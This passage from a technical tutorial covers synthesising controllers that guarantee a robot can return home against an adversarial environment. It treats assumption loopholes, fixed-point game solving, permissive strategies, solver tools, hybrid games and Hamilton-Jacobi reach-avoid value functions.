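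A third possibility is to assume that the other agent pursues a goal of its own. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) give a way to formalise this in *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*. The designer writes an environment specification, and the agent's strategy has to work only against environment strategies that enforce it. Suppose a cleaning machine occupies the only corridor to the dock and must eventually put itself away in a cupboard. If the designer assumes it will do so, the robot can wait. The guarantee then depends on the cleaner having that goal and being able to achieve it.

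### Who moves first

A diagram of possible transitions omits what each party knows when it moves, so it does not fully determine a game. Alur and colleagues compare two environments for a process that controls a switch x. One environment sets a second switch y without seeing the new value of x, and the other sees that value first. Both can produce the same sequences of states, but only the environment that sees x first can guarantee that the switches always match.

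A forced return in ATL already covers the better-informed environment, so for the agent the difference matters only once it can choose at random.

In the earlier two-door example, an agent and a guard choose doors at the same time, and the agent passes if their choices differ. Even if the agent can try again after a match, it still has no deterministic strategy that guarantees passage, because some sequence of guard choices matches the agent's choice in every round.

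If the agent tosses a fair coin in each round, it passes with probability one half whatever the guard does, so it is still inside after n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ (about 0.1 per cent for n = 10). A biased coin is worse. If the agent chooses the left door 70 per cent of the time and the guard always stands on the left, the agent passes with probability 0.3 per round and is still inside after ten rounds with probability 2.8 per cent.

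If a match means capture, the agent gets only one attempt and its chance of success is one half. It cannot improve on this, because a guard who also tosses a fair coin catches it half the time.

These probabilities hold only if the guard doesn't learn the result of the toss before choosing. If the agent turns towards its door too early, or uses a random-number generator whose seed the guard knows, the guard can match it every time. A model with simultaneous moves therefore makes assumptions about timing and secrecy that the engineer has to check. *Concurrent Reachability Games* recommends the model for systems in which moves are truly simultaneous, and for distributed systems in which neither side sees the other's move until the combined effect appears.

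There are also games in which the agent can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes but never reach 1. Suppose the agent is hiding from an opponent who has a single snowball. If it runs while the opponent waits, or stays hidden while the opponent throws, it gets home. If it runs during the throw, it is hit. If it hides and the opponent waits, they play another round. An agent that has a 1 per cent chance of running in each round gets home with probability at least 99 per cent. A smaller chance of running makes success more likely but the wait longer. No strategy achieves probability 1, because an opponent who knows the strategy can throw in the first round when the agent might run.

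Anyone who claims that an agent "can get home" should specify whether it can do so with certainty, with probability 1, or with probability arbitrarily close to 1. According to *A survey of stochastic omega regular games*, the three coincide in turn-based games without chance but differ in games with simultaneous moves. For finite games with simultaneous moves, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent reachability games*, give algorithms that find in linear time the states from which the agent can win with certainty, and in quadratic time the sets of states for the other two conditions.

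### When the environment breaks the assumptions

A specification of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" requires nothing once the assumption has failed. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) gives the example of an electricity grid that utility companies must keep stable, provided every consumer always stays within an agreed limit. If one consumer exceeds the limit once, the companies satisfy the specification even if the grid is unstable from then on.

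Robust ATL replaces true and false with five values. For a condition that should always hold, they indicate whether it holds always, at all but finitely many moments, infinitely often, at least once, or never. An implication is fully true if the guarantee holds to at least the same degree as the assumption. For example, if consumers exceed their limits only finitely often, the companies must keep the grid stable at all but finitely many moments.

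Robust ATL can also express repeated return, which ordinary ATL cannot, and its model checking still takes polynomial time. But the grid specification needs the larger logic robust ATL*, whose model checking takes doubly exponential time, as for ATL*. The scale is also coarse, because one overload and a million overloads both count as finitely many. A single brief violation by a consumer would therefore permit a million unstable moments.

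If the length of a disruption matters, the specification needs time limits. In *Synthesizing Bounded-Time 2-Phase Recovery*, Bonakdarpour and Kulkarni take a real-time program that works without faults and add recovery in two stages, first to an acceptable set of states and then to the ideal set, which corresponds to the home set. One of their examples is a boiler that normally operates at 10 to 20 atmospheres and can safely spend a short time at 20 to 40. When a fault pushes the pressure above 40, a fast-acting valve lowers it to the acceptable range, and then a slower valve with a larger effect returns it to normal.

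They study four versions of the requirement, with time limits θ and δ:

| Version | What must happen after a fault | Complexity of synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Reach an acceptable state within θ; from any acceptable state, reach home within δ | NP-complete |
| Ordered-strict | As above, but the acceptable state reached first must lie outside home | NP-complete |
| Relaxed | Reach an acceptable state within θ and home within δ, with both times counted from the same moment | NP-complete |
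| Graceful | Reach home within δ from an acceptable state and within θ from any other | Polynomial |

The strict and relaxed versions can also be solved in polynomial time if the program must never leave the set of acceptable states once it enters. These complexity results are all in terms of the size of a graph that can be exponentially larger than the program's description.

Assumptions also give the agent a loophole. Aminof and colleagues reduce synthesis under an environment specification to ordinary synthesis for the formula Env → Task, which is true if the task succeeds or the assumption fails. In the corridor example, a solver given only this implication might return a controller that parks the robot in front of the cupboard. The cleaning machine can then never put itself away, so the assumption is false and the implication is true, even though the robot never goes home.

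To exclude such cases, Aminof and colleagues require that the environment have at least one strategy that enforces the assumption whatever the agent does. The cleaner has no such strategy as long as the robot can block the cupboard, so the designer has to change the model or the assumption before synthesis. In a turn-based game, the designer can equivalently use the solver to check whether the agent can force a violation of the assumption, and reject the specification if it can.

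A controller can abuse some assumptions that pass this test. Suppose a designer assumes that people will keep at least a metre away from the robot. People can always enforce this assumption by stepping back, but a controller may exploit it by driving straight at them. Robust ATL does not prevent this either, because an agent that weakens the assumption weakens its own obligation to the same degree.

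If an assumption only limits individual moves, such as the strength of a gust, the designer can leave the excluded moves out of the transition table so that no path in the model violates the assumption. Other assumptions should require only what the environment can do without the agent's cooperation. The designer should also forbid the agent to obstruct or threaten the parties whose behaviour the guarantee depends on, and should check the synthesised strategy for moves whose only purpose is to make an assumption fail.

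## Solving a finite game and extracting the controller

Once the designer has chosen a formula and specified the environment's possible moves, a program can compute the winning region of a finite game exactly. It works backwards from the home set, repeatedly finding the states from which the agent can guarantee that its next step ends in a given set.

### Working backwards from home

For a set X of states, the *controlled predecessor* Cpre(X) contains every state where the agent has a move that leads into X whatever the environment does:

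Cpre(X) = {q : at q the agent has a move x such that δ(q, x, y) ∈ X for every environment move y}

On the roof, Cpre({dock}) contains the dock, where the robot can stay, and the strip, from which it can drive in. It does not contain the middle, because a gust on the straight route would blow the robot over the edge.

The algorithm for a forced return has three steps:

1. Let X be the home set.
2. Compute Cpre(X) and add its states to X.
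3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

On the roof, X grows from {dock} to {dock, strip} and then to {dock, strip, middle}. It stops there because a gust can always keep the robot in the far corner. The final X is the winning region W. Every round except the last adds at least one state, so a game with n states needs at most n rounds.

If there is a failure set, the program excludes its states in step 2. *Rabin Games Revisited* (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026) builds this exclusion into the operator, which then returns only safe states that have a move whose outcomes are all safe.

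### Least and greatest fixed points

When the loop stops, X satisfies the equation X = home ∪ Cpre(X). A solution of such an equation is a *fixed point*, and the notation W = μX.(home ∪ Cpre(X)) means that W is the smallest one.

The equation can have larger solutions. On the roof, W together with the far corner is also a solution, because driving back from the corner leads either to the middle or to the corner again, and the enlarged set contains both. The set of all five states is another, because a robot that has gone over the edge stays there. Only the smallest solution is the set of states from which the agent can force a return. The number of the round in which a state enters this set is an upper bound on the steps the agent needs to get home from that state.

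The symbol ν stands for the largest solution. To compute it, the program starts with all the states and repeatedly removes those that fail the condition, until none do. This suits requirements that must hold forever, since a state should stay in the set unless the requirement eventually fails from there. Both kinds of fixed point exist because enlarging X never makes Cpre(X) smaller.

Replacing μ by ν can produce a useful requirement. The set νX.(home ∪ (safe ∩ Cpre(X))) contains the states from which the agent can ensure that it either gets home safely or stays safe forever, depending on what the environment does. It includes the far corner, because the robot can keep trying to leave. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby prove in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that no formula of standard ATL expresses this requirement, although a solver can compute the set as easily as W.

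### A docking robot with a limited battery

A robot moves along a corridor with its dock at one end. Its state consists of the distance k to the dock (0 to 4 cells), the charge c (0 to 8 units) and the number b of moves that an opponent may still cancel (0 to 2). This gives 5 × 9 × 3 = 135 states.

Away from the dock, the robot can drive one cell in, drive one cell out or wait. Each attempt to drive uses one unit of charge, even if the opponent cancels it, and waiting uses none. When the robot is in the dock, the next step restores the charge to 8 and the opponent's cancellations to 2, and after that the robot can set out again. The home set contains all states with k = 0.

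To get home, the robot needs k successful moves, and the opponent can make it waste b more. Away from the dock, it can therefore force a return exactly when c ≥ k + b. The algorithm finds the same states in six rounds:

| Round | Distance and cancellations (k, b) | Charge needed | States added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | k = 0, any b | any | 27 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | at least 1 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 0), (1, 1) | at least 2 | 14 |
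| 3 | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) | at least 3 | 18 |
| 4 | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) | at least 4 | 15 |
| 5 | (4, 1), (3, 2) | at least 5 | 8 |
| 6 | (4, 2) | at least 6 | 3 |

W therefore contains 93 of the 135 states, including 27 of the 45 in which both cancellations remain. If the opponent cooperated, the robot would need only c ≥ k, which holds in 35 of those 45 states. In the eight of these 35 that lie outside W, a path home exists but the opponent can block it.

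One of these eight states is easy to reach. A robot that leaves the dock with a full battery and drives out four cells has 4 units left, exactly enough to return. A single cancellation then strands it one cell from the dock.

The *slack* c − k − b starts at 6 and determines how far the robot can safely go. A successful outward move lowers it by two, because the robot has one unit less and one cell further to return. Inward moves leave it unchanged. Cancelled moves do too, because the robot loses one unit and the opponent loses one cancellation. The robot can force a return as long as the slack is not negative, so it can safely go out three cells but not four.

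The model has a flaw that the winning region does not reveal. If the opponent cancels the first move of a trip, the robot is still in the dock, and the next step restores the opponent's cancellation. The opponent can therefore keep the robot in the dock forever. The robot then satisfies every requirement about returning but never does any work. The designer can fix this by restoring the cancellations only when the robot arrives from outside.

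### Extracting the controller

The *rank* of a state is the round in which the algorithm added it. A state enters in round i because the agent has a move there whose outcomes all have lower ranks. The controller is a table that stores one such move for each state. Chatterjee and Henzinger define the strategy this way for turn-based games in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011). The strategy needs no memory, and the rank of the starting state limits the number of steps the agent takes to get home. The docking robot's ranks are k + b, and the stored move is always to drive in.

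Storing just any move that keeps the agent inside W does not guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. The docking robot, for example, can stay inside W while waiting outside the dock forever.

Recomputing Cpre over the whole game in every round wastes time. A faster version looks at each transition only once:

1. Mark the home states and put them in a queue. For each state and each agent move there, set a counter to the number of possible environment replies.
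2. Take the next state from the queue. For every transition that leads to it, subtract one from the counter of the state and move where the transition starts.
3. When a counter reaches zero, every reply to that move leads to a marked state. If the state where the move starts is unmarked and safe, mark it, store the move and add the state to the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

The marked states form W, and the stored moves are the controller.

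Anyone who receives the table and the ranks can check them without trusting the solver. For each state in W outside home, they look up every outcome of the stored move and confirm that it is safe and has a lower rank. For the docking robot, this means checking 106 outcomes.

A negative result in a turn-based game also provides a strategy for the opponent. Chatterjee and Henzinger note that outside W the agent has no move into W, while the opponent always has a move that stays outside. A designer can use this strategy to see how the opponent prevents the return, then decide whether a real environment could do the same.

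### Keeping the ability to return

For maintained recoverability, the program first computes W and then νY.(W ∩ Cpre(Y)). It starts with W and repeatedly removes states where the agent has no move that guarantees the next state is in the remaining set. The docking robot can always wait, so the program removes nothing and all 93 states qualify.

For unconditional recoverability, the program replaces Cpre(Y) with the set of states whose successors all lie in Y, whether the controller or the environment chooses them. For the docking robot, the resulting set is empty because every state in W has a path to the dock, and from there the robot can drive out four cells and leave W. If the designer adds an interlock that blocks outward moves when the slack is below 2, all 93 states satisfy the unconditional requirement.

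A return strategy can end the agent's ability to return, as with the capsule that can land only once. The capsule's landing state is home and so belongs to W, but its only successor lies outside W. The program therefore removes the landing state from Y, and the return strategy leads out of the region where the agent keeps its ability to return.

This can happen even when a better return exists. Suppose the capsule could also fly to a runway in two steps and take off again from there. The single-use landing site is closer, so the table of ranks sends the capsule there. The designer can avoid this by recomputing the ranks with home ∩ Y as the target, which leaves only the runway. If the controller can force a visit to home ∩ Y from every state in Y, then repeated return holds throughout Y.

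The direct formula for repeated return is νY.μX.((home ∩ Cpre(Y)) ∪ Cpre(X)). The inner fixed point finds the states that can force a visit to a useful home state, and the outer one removes home states from which the agent cannot continue. Di Stasio and Vardi give an equivalent procedure:

1. Let H be the home set.
2. Find the states from which the agent can force a visit to H after at least one more move.
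3. Remove from H every state that step 2 did not find. If this removes any, go back to step 2.
4. Solve an ordinary forced-return game with the remaining H as the target.

For the capsule with a runway, step 3 removes the single-use site and keeps the runway. Without the runway, H becomes empty, so repeated return fails everywhere.

If the players move at the same time and the agent may choose at random, finding the states from which it can return with probability 1 requires a different operator. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) uses an operator that takes two sets of states, X and Y. A state qualifies if the agent can randomize its move so that, whatever the opponent does, the next state is certain to be in Y and has some chance of being in X. In the earlier two-door game with repeated attempts, the room qualifies because an agent that chooses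 each door with positive probability always has some chance of getting out.

### Leaving the agent more than one move

A controller that stores one move per state gives an operator or planner no freedom to pursue other aims. A *maximally permissive* controller forbids only moves that could violate the requirement. For maintained recoverability, the designer builds one by keeping every agent move whose outcomes all lie in Y. *DCSYNTH* (2019) uses the same construction to synthesize controllers from temporal requirements, computing the winning states with Cpre and keeping only the transitions between them.

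Under the resulting rule, the docking robot may wait or drive in at any time, but may drive out only if c ≥ k + b + 2. A planner can choose any move the rule allows without the robot ever losing its ability to force a return.

No most permissive controller exists for the return itself. For every number j, the strategy "wait j times, then drive in" brings the robot home, but a controller that permits all these strategies must permit waiting at every step, and so permits waiting forever. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove that a most permissive winning strategy exists only in games where the player's objective is essentially to stay inside a safe set. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) describes the same obstacle in supervisory control, where the ideal supervisor would have to disable an event "eventually",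 which a supervisor that decides from a finite history cannot do.

One solution is to limit the delay. Bernet and colleagues construct a strategy that permits everything any memoryless winning strategy permits. For repeated return, this amounts to a counter that resets at home and must not exceed the number of states outside home. The agent may move freely as long as it can still get home in time. In practice, a designer would probably choose a much shorter limit.

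A controller can also store conditions on moves instead of a list of permitted moves. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, compute *strategy templates*, which specify moves the agent must never make, moves it may make only finitely often, and groups of moves from which it must keep choosing. A template describes infinitely many winning strategies, so a controller may be able to switch to another one when an actuator fails. Templates also make it easier to add requirements later. In the paper's experiments, the method's advantage over existing approaches grew with the number of added requirements.

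The 2026 version for simultaneous moves also has to restrict probabilities. In the two-door game, suppose the agent tries the left door with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A guard who always stands at the right door then has about a 29 per cent chance of keeping the agent inside forever. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the agent gets out with probability 1. The template therefore requires the relevant probabilities to add up to infinity whenever a situation keeps recurring.

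### What solving costs

If the agent observes the full state, the time needed for a game with n states and m transitions is at most proportional to the following:

| Requirement | Time |
|---|---|
| One forced return | m |
| Any ATL formula of length l | m · l |
| Repeated return, by repeated forced-return games | n · m |
| Repeated return in a turn-based game, by Chatterjee and Henzinger's method | n² |
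| Any ATL* formula | doubly exponential in the formula's length |

Alur and colleagues prove the bound m · l for checking ATL formulas, and the same bound holds for CTL. Replacing collaborative recoverability with the adversarial requirement therefore does not raise the bound.

Chatterjee and Henzinger's improvement for repeated return matters most in dense games. With 10,000 states and 50 million transitions, n · m is 5 × 10¹¹, while n² is 10⁸. They also show how to update the result as a designer adds agent moves one at a time, or removes them one at a time. Each update takes time proportional to n on average, which could help the designer compare possible interlocks.

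Solving a game for an ATL* formula can take a long time because of the path condition, which the solver translates into an automaton that tracks how much of the condition a path has met. In Alur and colleagues' construction, the number of automaton states can be doubly exponential in the formula's length l. An expression such as 2^(2^l) is about 4.3 billion when l = 5. For a formula of fixed length, however, the solving time is polynomial in the size of the game. Repeated return is a short, fixed formula, so the worst case for ATL* is a poor guide to its solving time.

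### When the game has a compact description

The bounds in the table depend on the number of states and transitions, but engineers seldom list states or transitions explicitly. They describe a system by variables, such as whether each valve is open, and by rules for how those variables change. Forty on/off variables give about 1.1 trillion states, so even an algorithm that is linear in the number of states and transitions can take time exponential in the length of the description.

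The number of transitions grows similarly with the number of agents. If 20 agents each choose between two moves, the transition table has 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million, for every state. Laroussinie and colleagues study models that list the states but define the transitions by Boolean formulas. Checking ATL on these models is complete for Δ₃ᵖ, a complexity class that researchers believe extends well beyond polynomial time.

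The adversarial requirement can now be harder to check than the collaborative one. To check whether some next state lies in X, a program has to find one assignment that makes a Boolean formula true. To check whether a state is in Cpre(X), it has to find an assignment of the agent's variables that works for every assignment of the environment's variables. Alur and colleagues note that the first task is in NP, while the second may require PSPACE or more, depending on how the description combines the players' moves.

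*Symbolic* solvers avoid listing states by storing a whole set as a Boolean expression, usually in a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that tests one variable at a time and shares repeated parts. *DCSYNTH* computes Cpre by working upwards through such a diagram. At a variable that the environment controls, both branches must succeed, and at one that the agent controls, one successful branch is enough. The time is proportional to the number of nodes in the diagram, whereas listing every combination of ten input and ten output variables would take about a million steps. However, diagrams can become exponentially large, so the benefit depends on how regular the system is.

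A list with one bit for each possible state of the Algera bridge would need about 10²⁵ bytes, so the states can only be represented compactly. A symbolic solver might handle a system of this size and still fail on a much smaller one with less regular rules. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver will finish.

### Choosing a solver

The queue algorithm above is short enough for an engineer to implement directly for a game with a few million transitions. Larger or more complex problems usually need an existing tool. The synthesis tool CIF suits models with controllable and uncontrollable events, but a team that needs a forced return must separately check the resulting controller against the environment.

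For games with simultaneous moves, there are fewer tools. Anand, Baier and colleagues summarise what is available:

| Tool | What it handles | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | ATL | Apparently no longer available |
| GAVS+ | Reaching a target | No other requirements for simultaneous games |
| PRISM-games | Games with simultaneous moves and chance | No repeated return |
| Praline, EVE, MCMAS | Equilibria between players with their own goals | Only strategies without randomisation |
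| ConSTel | Safety and repeated return with probability 1 | Prototype |

ConSTel is their own tool, which they tested on examples adapted from the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools.

The main tools for general temporal requirements, such as Strix and ltlsynt, translate a formula in linear temporal logic into a *parity game*, in which every state has a number and the numbers that recur forever determine the winner. Di Stasio and Vardi study a more direct method based on Michael Rabin's 1972 algorithm. They improve its worst-case analysis but report no experiments, so it is not yet an alternative for engineers.

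*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) covers the four editions from 2018 to 2021 and reports that more tools solved more benchmarks every year. The problems in its linear-temporal-logic track are formulas, so the number of states in the game depends on how a tool constructs it. The organisers compare tools by how many problems they solve and by the size of the circuits they produce. An engineer choosing a tool should therefore look for benchmarks with a similar structure to the actual system, such as arbiters that share a resource between several clients, and then try the tool on a small version of that system.

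## Games over continuous and hybrid systems

The solvers described so far work on games with finitely many states. A vehicle's speed and a battery's charge vary continuously, so a game about them has infinitely many states, and the loop that adds controlled predecessors may never finish. Many machines are *hybrid systems*, which change continuously within discrete modes and jump between modes, for example when a valve opens or a leg leaves the ground. Algorithms can solve some restricted classes of hybrid games exactly. For most physical systems, engineers instead approximate a *value function*, whose sign at each state shows whether the agent wins from there.

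### Modes, flows and jumps

A hybrid game has the following parts:

- a finite set of *modes*;
- a *flow* for each mode, which determines how the continuous variables change and may depend on inputs from the agent and the environment;
- a *domain* for each mode, i.e. the states in which the system may stay in that mode;
- a set of *jumps* between modes, each with a *guard* (the condition under which the jump is possible) and a *reset* (a change in the variables when the jump happens);
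- a rule for who decides each jump.

In a waterway lock, the modes could be "filling", "draining" and "closed", with the water level as the continuous variable. The control software controls when the inlet valve closes, and the environment determines whether the valve jams. If the water reaches the top of the chamber, the system has to leave the filling mode, and the designer must specify whether the software or the environment determines the next mode.

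Published models divide control over delays and jumps in different ways. In *O-Minimal Hybrid Reachability Games* (Bouyer, Brihaye and Chevalier, 2010), the agent announces a delay and an action, and the environment may act first at any moment up to the end of the delay. In *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (Dima, Hammami and colleagues, 2024), each mode belongs to one player, who decides how long to stay and which jump to take. The first rule allows a valve to jam while the agent is waiting, whereas the second requires the designer to model such an interruption separately.

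The outcome also depends on whether the agent controls the length of the delay. Suppose the lock gate may open only while the level is between 6 and 10 decimetres. An agent that can specify the delay waits until the level is 8 and then opens the gate. Bouyer and colleagues contrast this with earlier hybrid games, in which a player can let time pass but cannot limit how much. In such a game the level may exceed 10 before the agent gets another move, so the agent does not win.

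### Where exact synthesis is possible

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid game whether the agent can force a return, because continuous variables can be used for unlimited arithmetic. A *counter machine* is a simple program with two counters that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary counter machine halts.

A hybrid system can simulate a program that uses counters by storing a count n as the number x = 2⁻ⁿ, so the count is zero when x = 1. To add 1 to the count, the system halves x by letting x fall at rate 2 while a second variable y rises from 0 at rate 1. When x reaches 0, the system jumps, and y is half the old value of x. To subtract 1, it doubles x by letting x fall at rate 1 while y rises at rate 2. If the home set is the mode in which the program halts, an algorithm that decides whether the system reaches it, even with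 no opponent, also decides whether the program halts.

Each decidable class excludes something that the construction needs:

| Class | Flows | Jumps | What the system cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed games | Every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1 | May reset clocks | Run two variables at different rates |
| Initialized singular games | Each variable has a constant rate in each mode | Must reset every variable whose rate changes | Keep the halved value for the next step |
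| Initialized rectangular games | Each rate may vary within a fixed interval | Must reset every variable whose interval changes | Keep the halved value for the next step |
| O-minimal games | May be nonlinear | Must reset all variables, whatever their old values | Carry any number across a jump |

In a timed game, guards compare clocks with whole numbers. Two sets of clock readings pass the same guards, now and later, if they have the same whole parts, the same clocks at whole numbers and the same order of fractional parts. Once a clock exceeds the largest number in any guard, its exact reading no longer matters. The infinitely many readings therefore fall into finitely many groups, and a program can solve the game on these groups.

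Dima and colleagues reduce initialized singular games to timed games. They first divide each variable by its rate. If the lock fills at 2 decimetres a minute, the guard "between 6 and 10 decimetres" becomes "between 3 and 5 minutes". Every variable then runs at rate 1 or stands still. A variable that stands still can hold only one of finitely many reset values, so the name of the mode can include that value. Each step preserves the agent's winning strategies, so an engineer can solve the timed game with an existing tool such as UPPAAL TIGA and translate the strategy back. Henzinger, Horowitz and Majumdar proved in 1999 that synthesis is also decidable for rectangular games, which can model a drifting clock or an uncertain leak.

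O-minimal games allow much richer motion. In an *o-minimal* structure, every set of real numbers that a formula can define is a finite union of points and intervals. Polynomials qualify, but the sine function over the whole line does not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. A path in such a game enters and leaves a region only finitely many times between jumps, and a jump erases all values, so each mode can be analysed separately. Bouyer and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute the winning states and a winning strategy whenever the logical theory of the structure is decidable, as it is for polynomials.

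These classes exclude most physical systems. When a canal lock switches from filling to draining, its water level changes rate without being reset. Positions, speeds and temperatures behave the same way. The exact methods are better suited to timers and communication protocols, or to a robot whose docking station always leaves it in the same pose. Outside the decidable classes, an engineer can still try the backward iteration, which gives an exact answer if it stops but is not guaranteed to stop.

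Abstractions that are exact without an opponent can also fail in games. One common method merges states from which the system can reach the same regions, ignoring how long it takes. Bouyer and colleagues describe two points on separate tracks, each of which alternates forever between good stretches, where the agent can win at once, and bad stretches, where the environment can make it lose. The method merges the two points because the system can reach both kinds of stretch from either one by waiting. But from one point the agent reaches a good stretch first and wins, while from the other it must first cross a bad stretch. The merged model correctly shows that a path to the goal exists, but wrongly implies that the two points are equally good against an opponent. To avoid this, Bouyer and colleagues also record the order in which each path crosses the regions.

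### Winning by stopping time

In a continuous-time model, a player can make infinitely many moves in a finite time, for example with delays of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a minute and so on. The clock then never passes one minute. Engineers call this *Zeno* behaviour, and either player can use it to win a game they would lose in reality.

Suppose a robot stands beside a dock that will close permanently in one minute. If the robot switches a lamp on and off with the delays above, the closing time never arrives, and the robot can still enter the dock from every state of the infinite path. The model therefore satisfies maintained recoverability, although no real controller can keep the dock open this way. Similarly, if the environment may act before the agent's delay ends and has an action that leads back to the same state, it can keep repeating that action without delay and prevent the agent from ever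 moving.

To prevent players from winning by keeping time from advancing, a designer can add a condition to the objective that makes the player responsible lose. A simpler option is to require a minimum delay between jumps, which real hardware usually has.

### The reach-avoid game

The alternative to exact synthesis comes from Isaacs's differential games. In a system with a single mode, the state x changes at a rate f(x, u, w), where the agent chooses the input u and the environment chooses w from a bounded *disturbance set*. The designer describes the home set by a function g, with g(x) ≤ 0 on that set, and the failure set by a function l, with l(x) ≥ 0 there. These functions are often signed distances. For example, g(x) can be the distance from x to the home set when x is outside it, and minus the distance from x to the set's edge when x is inside.

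Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, score a path with a payoff that, in this notation, is

J = min over s ≤ T of max{ g(x(s)), max over r ≤ s of l(x(r)) }.

For a given moment s, the outer maximum is negative only if the agent is home at s and has avoided failure up to then. The minimum selects the best moment before the deadline T, so a negative payoff means that the path satisfies safe U home by time T. As with U, a failure after the return does not count. A designer who wants to exclude later failures too can use max{ min g, max l }, with the inner minimum and maximum taken over the whole period.

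The agent tries to minimize J and the disturbance tries to maximize it. The standard theory lets the disturbance use a *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that assigns a disturbance signal to each input signal of the agent. If two input signals agree up to some time, the disturbance signals assigned to them must also agree up to that time. The disturbance can therefore react to the agent's current input but not to its future inputs.

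A disturbance that sees the agent's input before choosing its own has an advantage. Suppose the agent approaches home at speed |u − w|, where the agent's input u and the disturbance w can each be −1 or 1. A disturbance that sees u can copy it, so the agent never moves. If the agent could see w, it would choose the opposite value and move at speed 2. When the inputs add up, as when wind pushes against a motor, the order of choice makes no difference. Real wind does not depend on the motor's input, so giving the disturbance this advantage overestimates the adversary, but overestimating the adversary cannot make a positive verdict false.

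### The equation for the value function

The value V(x, t) is the payoff from state x at time t when both sides play as well as they can. Over a very short step,

V(now) = max{ l, min{ g, V(next) } },

where the agent chooses its input to make V(next) small and the disturbance chooses its own to make it large. This is the continuous form of the update for finite games: the maximum with l excludes failure states, the minimum with g includes home states, and the choice of inputs replaces the controlled predecessor.

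As the length of the step shrinks to zero, the rule becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs* equation for reach-avoid games:

max{ min{ V_t + H, g − V }, l − V } = 0, with V = max{ g, l } at time T.

V_t is the rate at which V changes with time in a fixed state. H is the rate at which it changes because the state moves, when the agent minimises and the disturbance maximises:

H = min over u of max over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

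The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes in each direction. V can have kinks, for example where two routes home are equally good. At those points it satisfies the equation in a generalised sense, and V is called a *viscosity solution*. The controller applies the input u that attains the minimum in H.

Fisac and colleagues prove this equation for systems whose home set, failure set and dynamics can all change with time, such as a drone returning to a moving ship. Earlier methods for such problems treated time as an extra dimension of the state, which made the computation much larger.

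Fisac and colleagues use l for the target and g for the constraint, so the two letters are swapped in their version of the equation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) defines g and l as here, but its background section uses Fisac's lettering for the equation, which swaps the roles of home and failure. Its main theorem places the two functions correctly.

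They also write H with the maximum over w outside the minimum over u, which gives the agent the information advantage. In their robot model, the disturbance adds to the velocity, so both orders give the same result. In the copying example above, their order would turn a loss into a win.

### Braking before a wall

A vehicle is y metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. The agent can accelerate or brake by at most 1 m/s², and a disturbance, such as a slope or a tailwind, can change the acceleration by at most δ. The failure set is y ≤ 0, so l = −y. The vehicle counts as home once it stops approaching the wall, so g = v.

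The agent's best choice is to brake fully, and the worst disturbance pushes forward with its full strength. The speed then falls at a rate of 1 − δ, so stopping takes v/(1 − δ) seconds and

v² / (2(1 − δ)) metres.

From 2 m/s, the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop if δ = 0 and 4 metres if δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.9 it needs 20 metres, and at δ ≥ 1 no distance is enough, because the disturbance can cancel the brakes. With δ = 0.5 and 3 metres left, the vehicle can stop if the disturbance is mild but cannot guarantee a stop against the worst disturbance. A small error in the disturbance bound changes the required distance much more when δ is near 1 than when it is near 0.

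If the vehicle can stop in time and the deadline is far enough away, the value function is

V = v² / (2(1 − δ)) − y,

which is minus the distance left when the vehicle stops. For example, take v = 2, y = 5 and δ = 0, so that V = −3. Suppose more than 5 seconds remain, because g must also fall to −3, which requires the vehicle to stop and then back away at 3 m/s. Extra time makes no difference, so V_t = 0. The shrinking distance raises V at a rate of 2 while the braking lowers it at a rate of 2, so H = 0. The other two terms are g − V = 5 and l − V = −2. The equation holds, since max{ min{0, 5}, −2 } = 0. With g and l exchanged, the left-hand side would be max{ min{0, −2}, 5 } = 5.

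### What the sign guarantees

If V = 0 in the braking example, the vehicle touches the wall at the moment it stops, which counts as a failure. Many papers still treat every state with V ≤ 0 as winning. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be wrong and corrects the corresponding result of Fisac and colleagues.

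In one example, a craft drifts forward at a fixed speed and must pass through a single point straight ahead. The agent can steer sideways at a speed of up to 1, and the adversary controls a crosswind that can push the craft sideways at up to 1. The adversary observes which way the agent first moves, then applies the wind in that direction at full force. The agent can cancel the wind from then on, but it cannot undo the first small deviation. It therefore always misses the point, but it can make the miss as small as it likes, so V = 0.

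Hirsch and colleagues therefore recommend that the home set exclude its boundary and the failure set include its boundary. For any fixed agent input, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must also form a convex set, meaning one that contains every velocity between any two of its members. Under these conditions, the agent can win from a state exactly when V < 0. Hirsch and colleagues consider the correction a technicality for practitioners, and it makes little difference to a designer who requires V to be below zero by a clear margin.

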